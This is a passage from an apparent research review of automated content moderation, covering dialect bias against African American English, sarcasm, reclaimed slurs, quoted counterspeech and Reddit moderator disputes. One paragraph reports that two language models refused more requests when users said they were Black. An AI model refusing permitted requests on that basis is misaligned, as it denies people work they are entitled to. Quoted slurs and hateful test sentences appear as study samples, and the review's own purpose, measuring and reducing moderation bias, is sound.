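The false flagging may come from the annotators, but using better-qualified ones did not solve the problem. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, three-quarters of the crowd workers were white, and Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of those who labelled Founta's tweets were in Venezuela. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled Waseem's collection, yet the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets as sexist twice as often.

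For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denying that racial inequality exists, were more likely to call the AAE posts racist. The correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and they did not predict how offensive people found the posts. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as both more racist and more offensive, but the effects were small. White and Black annotators did not differ in either study. Beliefs had a far stronger effect on ratings of anti-Black posts, which people who scored higher on the same scale were less likely to call racist (a correlation of −0.57). Choosing annotators by their beliefs would therefore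 do more to catch racist posts than to prevent false flagging of AAE.

What annotators know about a tweet seems to matter more. Founta's workers saw only the text, so their labels record how strangers react to words without knowing who is talking to whom. Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of workers judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, one also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and one was told the likely race of its author. Workers who saw only the text judged that AAE tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among those shown the dialect and 30.1% among those told the race.

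This experiment doesn't prove that naming the dialect is enough, because the instructions for the second and third groups also told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE, and gave examples. The workers may have been following that guidance, or trying not to seem prejudiced, rather than understanding the tweets better. The distinction may not matter much for a forum, since it can give its annotators or moderators the same guidance.

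A classifier then learns whatever patterns in the text best predict the labels. In a simple model that Sap and colleagues trained on Founta's tweets, the words that counted most towards "hateful" were two forms of the n-word common in AAE. Such a model will flag a greeting between friends as well as an attack. More complex models also make this kind of mistake. In an example from Xia and colleagues, one classified a tweet beginning "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh" as abusive.

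Perspective's problem with identity terms arose in the same way. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw found that even "I am a gay man" got a high toxicity score. Davidson and colleagues explain that many commenters had used "gay" as an insult, so it appeared disproportionately often in the training comments that people had labelled toxic. The classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

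The last step is the forum's threshold, which is the same for everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 1,000 acceptable comments in other varieties of English, 100 score above 0.6, 50 above 0.7, 20 above 0.8 and 5 above 0.9. Equally acceptable comments in AAE score 0.1 higher, and the forum automatically removes everything above its threshold.

| Threshold (invented example) | Wrong removals per 1,000 acceptable comments, other English | Wrong removals per 1,000 acceptable comments, AAE | Ratio |
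|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 20 | 4 |

A forum that raises its threshold removes fewer acceptable comments from both groups, but the ratio between their false positive rates gets worse. The forum may not notice, because the overall rate can look harmless. If it receives 9,000 acceptable comments in other English and 1,000 in AAE, a threshold of 0.8 gives an overall false positive rate of 2.3%. AAE speakers write a tenth of the acceptable comments, but theirs make up 22% of those wrongly removed. At 0.9, the overall rate falls to 0.65% and their share of the wrong removals rises to 31%.

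Sending these comments to a human moderator would help only if the moderator reads them correctly. A moderator unfamiliar with AAE may well agree with the classifier, as many of the crowd workers who weren't told the dialect would have.

### Attempted remedies

One approach is to keep the labels and stop the classifier from using dialect. Xia and colleagues did this with adversarial training. Their network turns each tweet into a list of numbers, from which one part predicts abuse and a second part, the adversary, predicts whether the tweet is AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the rest of the network to predict abuse while making the adversary no more accurate than a coin toss. In the second step, the network minimises αL(abuse) + (1 − α)L(coin toss), where the first L measures errors in predicting abuse, the second measures how far the adversary's prediction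 is from 0.5, and α sets the balance. The researchers used an α of 0.05 and found that a badly chosen value ruined the classifier.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several training methods for reducing bias in toxicity classifiers. A method designed to make the classifier ignore dialect cut the false positive rate on AAE tweets only from 16.8% to 16.1%. Training only on the third of the tweets that were hardest to classify worked better.

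Their most effective method was to correct the labels. The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English. If annotators had called the original toxic but a classifier rated the translation harmless, the researchers changed the label. This changed 954 labels, 12% of those on AAE tweets labelled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% on average.

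| Remedy | False positive rate on AAE, before | After | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Founta's data (Xia and colleagues) | 20.9% | 17.7% | Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3% |
| Adversarial training, Davidson's data (Xia and colleagues) | 38.3% | 42.6% | Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7% |
| Training on the hardest third (Zhou and colleagues) | 16.8% | 13.7% | F1 rose from 0.923 to 0.926 |
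| Relabelling (Zhou and colleagues) | 16.8% | 12.7% | F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.916 |

Adversarial training failed on Davidson's data, which had so few acceptable AAE tweets that the result is weak evidence for or against the method. The last two rows of the table look similar, but Zhou and colleagues also tested their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Training on the hardest third left the gap at 5.3 points, while relabelling cut it to 3.7.

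The small drop in F1 may not mean that relabelling made the classifier less accurate, because the test labels came from the same workers and contained the same mistakes. A classifier that correctly accepts a harmless AAE tweet is marked wrong if the tweet is labelled toxic in the test data. The researchers nevertheless warned against using their translation method on a real site, since GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and might add toxicity. They recommended recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets, which is slower and more expensive.

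Another option is to balance the training data. Dixon and colleagues proposed this for identity terms, and Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested it on a filter for image-generation prompts. They report that training the filter on equal numbers of examples from standard American English and five other varieties removed its bias against dialect. Most of the benefit came from the balance rather than from a more elaborate training objective. They acknowledge that many dialects have few labelled examples, though repeating the available ones more often in training can help.

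A forum that can't retrain its classifier might consider a separate threshold for AAE. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.9 for AAE and 0.8 for everything else would make the rate of wrong removals 2% for both. But the forum would have to guess every writer's dialect, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from written text "tricky and contended". Sabadin, Harding and Kingston also warn in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) that lowering a system's sensitivity to spare a dialect's speakers leaves them less protected.

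### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence doesn't establish that the gap has narrowed. Researchers have tested different systems on different kinds of text, so their figures can't be compared with those from 2019 to show a trend.

The most direct test of toxicity scores is a small study by a single researcher. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) ran toxic-bert, a free classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE. More AAE tweets than standard ones scored above every threshold except those at the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and used Blodgett's program to identify the dialect, two weaknesses the study shares with the early work. Toxic-bert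 is also old, and its documentation recommends a successor, Detoxify, which Ghimire did not test. The result should concern any forum still running toxic-bert, but it can't show whether newer systems are better.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite error in OpenAI's Moderation API, a current commercial service. It caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard American English, but only 26.9% of the same prompts in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Its false positive rate on harmless standard prompts was only 0.2%. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless standard prompts, 32.4% of those in AAE and 43.8% of those in Chicano English, but only 8.0% of those in Jamaican English. Unusual spelling alone didn't explain these shifts. When the researchers added random typos to standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions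 did, the filters reacted differently to the typos than to the dialects.

These prompts were image descriptions that a language model had translated into each dialect, so the percentages don't apply to forum posts. They do show that a fix for one dialect could be wrong for another, and that a low false positive rate doesn't prove equal treatment. A service may leave AAE speakers' posts up and still miss more of the abuse written in AAE, including some aimed at those speakers.

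The problem with identity terms has persisted since the early classifiers. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services in 2024: Perspective and those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. They did not test dialect. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google Cloud's service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did better overall, but all five tended to flag harmless posts about certain minorities.

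The evidence for language models is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Phi-3-Medium, Phi-4, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers collected 17,479 real AAE tweets, had another model translate them into standard English, and asked the tested models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 15% to 53% of the pairs. Translation errors may explain some of these changes, though three native AAE speakers checked a sample of 2,000 and all three agreed about the meaning in 91% of cases. A model that misreads the sentiment of an AAE post could easily misjudge its civility, but sentiment is not the same as toxicity, and stronger models may do better.

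In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a different pattern in how two smaller open models answered users. The models refused more requests when the user said he was Black, but almost none when the request was in AAE. This resembles the old identity-term problem more than a penalty on dialect, although answering a request is a different task from moderating a post. They also cite research by Deas and colleagues showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American language from the text used to train language models. African American language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. Classifiers that wrongly flag AAE may therefore have left language models with less of it to learn from.

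A forum that uses policy-as-prompt can add guidance on AAE to the model's instructions, much as Sap and colleagues did for their crowd workers. None of these recent tests measured whether such guidance reduces wrong removals. A forum could check by asking members who speak AAE to pick out acceptable posts, then running the model on those posts with and without the guidance.

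## Sarcasm, banter and quoted insults

An acceptable post can look abusive for reasons other than dialect. Friends insult each other for fun, and people who complain about a slur often repeat it. A member can also humiliate someone in polite words, and a classifier trained mainly on rude language is likely to miss this.

### How the same words change meaning

A sarcastic writer relies on readers to notice that the literal meaning is false. "Great point, professor" is mockery only if the point was poor or the person is no professor, and a reader can't tell either from the comment alone. Linguists call an insult mock impoliteness when the words are rude but the situation makes clear that no offence is meant. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) describes how drag queens trade insults and anti-gay slurs, partly to bond and partly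 to toughen each other against real abuse. They are also reclaiming those slurs by using among themselves words that were aimed at them.

Someone who quotes an insult may be reporting it or arguing against it. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and a member who writes "he called me a moron" has only mentioned the insult. Polite contempt relies on readers to infer the insult. "I'm sure that's the best someone like you can manage" contains no rude word, but it implies that the other person is an inferior kind of person.

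Suppose a member of a gardening forum writes "My third cactus has just rotted," another replies "Well done, genius. You've killed another one," and someone reports the reply. Read in the thread, the reply looks like teasing, and most moderators would leave it up. Read on its own, it looks like a cruel remark to someone who has caused a death.

The two members' history could strengthen that verdict or reverse it. If they have joked about each other's dead plants for years, there is nothing to enforce. If the writer has spent the past week following the other member from thread to thread and sneering at every post, the comment is part of a harassment campaign. The forum's customs and rules matter too. In a thread where members hold mock funerals for their plants, even a stranger could make this joke. In a beginners' section that bans mocking people's mistakes, the moderator might remove it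 even between old friends, because newcomers who don't know them may be put off asking questions.

A classifier given both the reply and its parent comment has the context about the cactus, but not about the week of sneering.

### Mock insults and reclaimed slurs

The best-known study of this problem, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), used Perspective to score the tweets of prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated many of their accounts more toxic than accounts run by white nationalists. One of the tweets, by Darienne Lake, reads "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol."

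Comparing whole accounts tests whether the score is a good way to decide what to review first. A moderator who began with the highest-scoring accounts would have reached some of the drag queens before the white nationalists. The comparison doesn't give a false positive rate, since some of the drag queens' tweets may have been hostile and some of the white nationalists' harmless.

In research described in USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), Rebecca Dorn found a related pattern across gender groups. Tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the less represented a group was, the higher its tweets scored.

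HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, isolates the effect by using the same word in hateful and harmless sentences. For example, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, while "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless. According to Sabadin and colleagues, four systems correctly accepted only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, and the two commercial services did worst. Yet all four accepted almost all harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

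If that is right, better training data should help. Newer systems do seem to have improved, but they haven't solved the problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems, including two current models built for moderation, could tell harmful sentences from similar harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but were still close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters.

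Díaz and colleagues argue that a forum shouldn't allow slurs just because both people are happy with them, since two homophobes can also enjoy trading anti-gay slurs. Not everyone in a community takes part in its banter, and someone new to the drag scene may mistake it for malice. On a public site, the readers also include people who have never met either speaker. A moderator therefore has to know something about the writer, the recipient and the likely readers. Software could get some of this from members' past posts, but the forum would have to ask people for the rest, such as their sexuality, and many would have good reason not to answer.

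### Quoted insults

Arguments against abuse often repeat abusive words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether software can distinguish abuse from counterspeech, which is a reply that challenges hateful or false claims. They collected 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement and a reply that rejected it while repeating some of its words. In one pair, the statement is "Jews are born greedy", and the reply traces the charge to medieval stereotypes.

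Some pairs concerned misinformation, mostly about vaccines. The table gives results for the pairs about hate speech.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 with guidance | 1.6% | 22.4% |

The guidance in the last row was a longer prompt that explained the difference between using and mentioning hateful language, with examples of both and instructions to reason step by step before answering. It removed more than four-fifths of the wrong flags, but the model missed a few more violations. The margins of error are wide (about five points either way for GPT-4 without guidance), but the improvement is large enough to be useful. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model may need less guidance.

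GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the counterspeech that contained quotation marks and only 7% of the rest, even though quotation marks should make the distinction easier. The percentages imply that only about seven of these replies had quotation marks, which is very weak evidence by itself, but the misinformation pairs showed the same pattern, at 25% with quotation marks and 10% without. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. A forum member who quotes the abuse she received in full, so that moderators can see how bad it was, may run the greatest risk of having her post removed.

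Experts wrote the counterspeech about hate, so it was probably tidier than what angry people write on a forum. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that a writer may quote a slur in bad faith, as an excuse to publish it. Guidance that protects counterspeech would protect some of these posts too.

### Polite hostility

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) reproduces a Reddit thread about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Poland. One user asks why the refugees think it is okay to protest in a country that isn't theirs. The question contains no insult, but the paper's annotators agreed that it implied something negative about the refugees. The next user replies that maybe they think human rights are for all humans. The annotators classed this mildly sarcastic reply as counterspeech.

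In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested how often commercial services from five providers miss implicit hostility. They compared hateful comments from news sites, where the abuse was mostly explicit, with two collections of implicit hate speech. One, ToxiGen, includes machine-written statements, such as the claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The other, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contains posts by real people.

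| Service | Missed, explicit news comments | Missed, ToxiGen | Missed, Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Cloud | 1.8% | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 75.4% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google Cloud's figures look best only because it flagged so much overall, including 39% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen and half of the harmless posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the misses, drawn from ToxiGen and a collection of more explicit posts. They judged 7% to 12% of them, depending on the service, not to be hateful, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, in some cases because they needed more context.

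The threshold was probably too high for this kind of text, and a lower one would have caught more hateful statements. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, and it scored a hateful statement above a harmless one about 83% of the time. But the threshold didn't cause all the errors. The researchers found that cheerful words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had pulled down the scores of hateful statements that the tool missed. The test covered only hatred of groups, not condescending remarks to individual forum members, which are no easier to detect.

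### Whether the conversation helps

In early experiments, showing annotators the surrounding conversation changed fewer of their decisions than one might expect. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had people label comments from Wikipedia discussions with and without the previous comment and the discussion's title. In one experiment, 5% of the comments ended up with the opposite label. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, a 2021 study of tweets, found that context changed 12% of labels (1,070 in all), 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic.

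The researchers found that the conversation was not particularly important in 31% of the changes they examined. Annotators had either made a mistake in one of the two rounds or chosen arbitrarily because the comment was unclear with or without the conversation.

The difference was more striking for news comments. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos et al., 2021) used a collection of replies that crowd workers had labelled with the parent comment in view. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the labels for 9,903 of these replies with those from the original workers, who had seen each reply alone. The original workers had called 7.2% of the replies toxic, while those who saw the parent comment called only 1.2% toxic. Different people did the labelling, so the parent comments may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result is consistent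 with the tweet study, in which people who could see what a comment was replying to were mostly more lenient.

Context has helped classifiers less consistently than it has helped people. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the previous comment and found no evidence that any improved accuracy. This is less surprising given how easily new mistakes can cancel the gains. If context reverses the right answer for 5% of comments, and a classifier uses it to correct half of those, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. New mistakes on 2.6% of the other comments would offset that rise. A classifier trained on comments that people labelled in isolation also can't learn from those labels how a parent comment changes the right answer.

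Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on replies with and without the parent comment pasted in, and compared its scores with those of people who had seen the parent. Perspective's errors grew as the researchers narrowed the test to replies whose human ratings depended more on context. They concluded that the benefit of adding context may be visible only among such replies. An average over a whole forum can therefore hide a real improvement on sarcasm and banter, where moderators most need help.

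More recent studies have found more benefit from context. *Context Matters* (2025) tested four classifiers on replies to tweets and found that they performed substantially better when given the parent tweet as well as the reply. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) gave language models short notes on context along with 4,500 comments from YouTube and TikTok. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 331 fewer toxic comments with the notes than without them. Some notes did not cover the topics that commenters went on to discuss, and any forum that described each thread to the model in advance would have the same problem.

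### Language models and the word "you"

A language model given the whole thread may not use it well. Yue and Vance tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with five smaller open models, on comments from news sites. Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments and flagged 22% as toxic, compared with 7.6% for crowd workers. Sonnet flagged 27% of a smaller sample.

Many of the extra flags fell on comments that addressed someone directly. Among comments the crowd considered acceptable, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" (or "your" and similar words) and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. The researchers then changed only "you" to "they". Haiku had called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but it accepted the version with "they". Among clearly acceptable comments at least two replies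 deep in a thread, the change cut the share it flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. This is a serious fault in a moderator of banter, because people usually tease each other in the second person.

The crowd may have been wrong about some of these comments. None of the workers who judged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" called it toxic, but many forum moderators would flag it, as Haiku did. Still, the pattern was as strong among comments that had received no negative votes of any kind. Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without a "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more, a gap that is hard to explain by insults everyone had overlooked.

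Haiku's flag rate rose with each level of reply, while the crowd's stayed almost flat. The gap between them grew by 1.29 percentage points per level, and showing Haiku the parent comment raised that to 1.59. Sonnet's gap hardly changed. Where either comment addressed someone, rewriting the pronouns in both removed only a quarter of Haiku's excess, so something else about people answering each other back was also causing flags.

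Asking a general question about toxicity causes part of the problem, so a forum that supplies its own rule should expect a different result, though it may not be different enough. When Yue and Vance asked Haiku about personal attacks on Wikipedia, it still flagged acceptable comments containing "you" 7.8 percentage points more often than other acceptable comments. When they asked about abuse on Reddit, the difference was 5.4 points. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either, as Sonnet wrongly flagged 51.5% of the acceptable comments with four or more second-person words.

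### When people see the thread and still disagree

These errors can be fixed, at least in principle. A forum can explain quotation in the prompt, add more examples of slurs used in a friendly way to the training data, and test whether its model penalizes the word "you" by editing a few hundred old comments. A moderation system could also look up whether two members are old friends. Sarcasm is harder, because people who have read the whole thread often disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic.

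Schouten and colleagues had three fluent or native speakers of each of six languages annotate nearly 3,000 Reddit comments. The annotators saw the original post and a run of replies, much as a moderator would. Their agreement on whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two people, and was 0.35 in English. Their agreement on sarcasm averaged 0.19, ranging from −0.07 in Turkish to 0.46 in Dutch. The sarcasm figures are rough because they cover only comments in which all three annotators had found a toxic implication, between 19 and 62 per language. The annotators judged toxicity by whether anyone might perceive the comment as negative, and a narrower rule would probably have produced more agreement.

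The English annotators then reviewed 47 comments that they had agreed were toxic by implication, to find out why they had described the implications differently. All three had originally given the same answer in 34% to 82% of cases, depending on the question about what the comment implied, such as whom it targeted. Some differences were slips, which they corrected. Other answers were different but compatible, because a comment can attack a president and his voters at once. Once the researchers counted compatible answers as agreement, the annotators agreed in at least 72% of cases on every question.

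Most of the remaining differences came from readings that the annotators could not reconcile but accepted as reasonable. More context wouldn't have settled these unless the writer explained what he meant, and a writer accused of an insult has a reason to say he was joking. A stronger model would still have to choose one reading, and some members would have good grounds to object whichever it chose.

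## Five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities

Moderators, like annotators, often judge the same comment differently. Reddit records these disagreements in each subreddit's log of moderator actions. Some communities publish their logs by inviting an account called publicmodlogs, which copies the entries to a public feed. In *The Gray Area*, Shayan Alipour and colleagues used five years of these logs to study how often moderators overrule each other or their software, and whether language models can predict the final decision.

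The researchers picked the 24 subreddits with the most data and kept only approvals and removals, which left 4,272,178 actions on about 3.7 million comments. 783 human moderators took 55.9% of the actions, and 67 bots took the rest. Most of the communities are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so their moderators probably have more to disagree about than moderators of hobby forums. Teams that choose to publish their logs may also be unusually willing to correct mistakes. The researchers ended the data on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to avoid any effect of language models on moderation. The bots are therefore an older generation of tools, mainly keyword filters.

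### How AutoModerator works

The most important of those tools is AutoModerator. Chad Birch, a Reddit moderator, built it in 2013, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that each rule combines one or more checks with an action. A check looks for listed words, phrases or patterns in a field such as the title or body of a post. It can also test the post's length, how many users have reported it, or the account's age and reputation. A subreddit could hold every comment that contains "idiot" and comes from an account less than a week old. Rules can also remove a post or report it to the moderators.

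AutoModerator removed 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of everything moderators removed. By Reddit's count, the automated share has since grown to 68.6% of more than 81 million removals, apparently for the second half of 2025, though that figure also includes newer moderation apps. Reddit now also has a system called Rules Hub, which Android Authority says uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a rule.

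AutoModerator cannot judge intent. In one logged case, it removed a comment beginning "fellow europoor here", whose author joked about keeping his body fat up until spring, because "europoor" was on a list meant to catch racism. In another, it removed a comment about people who were "too entrenched in education" because a filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Moderators could fix the second filter by making it match only at the start of a word, although it would still catch "trend" and "trench". The first filter worked as written. Moderators could delete "europoor" from the list, but the filter would then miss the word when someone used it as an insult.

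Moderators have trouble finding such mistakes. Members report violations that a filter misses, but they can't see a comment that was wrongly removed, and its author may not complain. One of the five moderators Song and colleagues interviewed said he rarely searched the log for bad removals. Two tested their rules by posting from fake accounts, which shows how a filter treats a few invented comments but not how it will treat thousands of real ones. Song and colleagues built a tool that runs a draft rule on a community's existing posts and lists the most likely mistakes first. Ten moderators who tried it wrote more precise rules.

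### What counts as a dispute

In the study, a case is a comment and all the actions moderators took on it. A case is disputed if different moderators took opposite actions. For example, if AutoModerator removes a comment, one moderator restores it and a second removes it again, that is one disputed case with three actions. The researchers treat the last action as the correct decision.

They report that about one case in seven was disputed, but the underlying figure, 13.54%, is a share of actions, not cases. Each dispute takes at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions in disputed cases can cover at most about 289,000 comments, which is under 8% of the 3.7 million.

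The same care is needed with the figures on bots, which have several different denominators.

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 13.5% belonged to disputed cases | All 4,272,178 logged actions |
| 46.1% belonged to disputes involving a bot | The 578,251 actions in disputed cases |
| 87.0% began with a bot and ended with a human | Dispute sequences, each counted once |
| 95.5% were removals | First actions by bots in disputes |

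The 46% and the 87% can both be true because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of disputes. When a bot removes a comment and a moderator restores it, the dispute adds two actions to the log. Two moderators who keep reversing each other can add many more, so long disputes between moderators count for more in the 46%.

This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. At least 92% of the sequences began or ended with a bot. For the remaining 8% to contain more than half of the actions, disputes among people would need about 14 times as many actions as those involving a bot, or at least 28 on average. Perhaps the researchers filtered the data differently for the two calculations. Duplicate entries may also have inflated some counts, since a moderator surveyed for *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) complained of up to three log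 entries for the same content. Both figures show that bots are involved in a great many disputes, but neither is precise enough to establish the number.

### How often the bots were wrong

At most about 7% of bot actions can have started a dispute, so the 87% doesn't mean that bots are usually wrong. Bots took about 1.88 million actions in all. The disputes that involved them contain 266,786 actions, at least two per dispute, so there were no more than about 133,000 such disputes.

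In 93% of the sequences running from a bot to a human, a bot removed a comment and a human directly approved it afterwards. This is unsurprising, because a moderator who agrees with a removal doesn't create a dispute. Nearly all disputes that start with a bot's removal are therefore cases where someone restored the comment.

Some of those approvals were probably not corrections. AutoModerator can hold a comment until a moderator approves it, and the log may well record this as a removal by AutoModerator followed by an approval by a moderator. According to one notice in the data, a subreddit was filtering every comment by default because its moderators feared intervention by Reddit's staff, so approving comments there was routine. The researchers also found that nearly 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review, which reveals little about any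 individual comment.

But 7% could also be far too low an estimate of the bots' error rate, because removals that nobody reviewed were counted as undisputed. In the political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot" and "insane", including one whose author said he was scrolling "like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed such removals, but that may be because they wanted a strict filter or because they never looked. To find the real false positive rate, moderators would have to judge a random sample of the bots' removals without seeing what the bots did.

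### How bots change moderators' work

A bot that removes comments saves moderators from finding them, but moderators still have to write its rules and check its decisions. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues spent over a year as Reddit moderators and interviewed 16 others about AutoModerator. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but changed the nature of the work and may have added unnecessary tasks.

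Some of the added work comes from users asking moderators to restore their posts. In MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), Jhaver cites posts about Donald Trump's remark on grabbing women's genitals. AutoModerator flagged them for offensive language even though that language was the topic, and the users who wrote them had to ask moderators to restore them. Yet Robert Peck, who moderated two subreddits with millions of followers each, told the magazine that he would be "lost without" AutoModerator. He used it to spot the repetitive titles of spam accounts, which requires no judgement of tone.

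*The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, a study of 156 subreddits, found that human moderators did more moderation work after their communities handed some of it to bots. The paper presents this as good news because it suggests that bots strengthen moderators' role as community managers. But some of the extra work could have been correcting the bots' mistakes.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about the queue where reported and filtered posts wait for review. Apart from four who avoided it, the moderators used the queue most often to check what automated filters had caught. One said he could usually clear up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each, which is enough time to see that "entrenched" is harmless but not to read a thread.

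Many decisions take longer. More than 84% of respondents at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation, the writer's history or earlier decisions about them. A moderator who had automated nearly everything on two very large subreddits thought this was the wrong use of people's time. "Honestly, automate moderation away," he wrote, so that moderators could work on building the community. Others insisted on reading filtered posts first, so that members whose posts the software had wrongly caught wouldn't have to wait.

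### What people disagree about

Bots account for many of the disputes, but human moderators also overrule each other. The reason a moderator or bot recorded is the best clue to what a dispute was about, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had an intelligible one. The researchers sorted these reasons by type of rule, excluding reasons that applied to whole threads.

Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also more common among disputed cases. Brigading is when a group of users from one subreddit goes to another to sway its discussions. Formatting rules, by contrast, accounted for nearly 11% of undisputed cases, since moderators can check them objectively, for example by counting the characters in a title.

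These shares combine disputes among people with corrections of bots, so some of the hate-speech cases will be mistakes like the one over "europoor". That explanation is less convincing for trolling and brigading, which depend on the writer's intent. A brigader's comment may be polite, and a moderator who recognises the name from another subreddit may remove it after a colleague has approved it.

Complaints about moderators were another common theme in disputed comments. In one, a user asked why the moderators hadn't explained which posts they were deleting and why. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that nearly every large subreddit removed criticism of moderators, but moderators evidently don't always agree on where criticism becomes abuse.

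Some reversals are accidents rather than differences of principle. Nearly three-quarters of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey had at some point worked on the same item as a colleague without realising it, and some of them had made opposite decisions as a result. The survey also found that 58% said they consulted fellow moderators during a review. When moderators settle a disagreement in a private chat before anyone acts, it never reaches the log, so the study includes some accidental reversals and misses some real disagreements.

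When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it was usually more experienced. Across 11,587 pairs of opposite actions, that moderator had served 51 days longer on average, with a margin of error of two weeks. The researchers call this a "hierarchy of competence", but 51 days is a small difference in a group whose members had started as early as 2012. Senior moderators may also feel freer to overrule newcomers than newcomers do to overrule them. Because the study treats the last action as correct, it can't distinguish better judgement from greater authority.

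### Six language models on the same cases

To test whether language models could settle such disputes, the researchers drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, 24,000 in all. Half were disputed and half undisputed, and each half contained equal numbers of final approvals and final removals. The researchers used policy-as-prompt, giving each model a comment and its subreddit's name, description and rules, then asking whether to approve or remove the comment. They scored the models on how well their answers matched the last action in the log.

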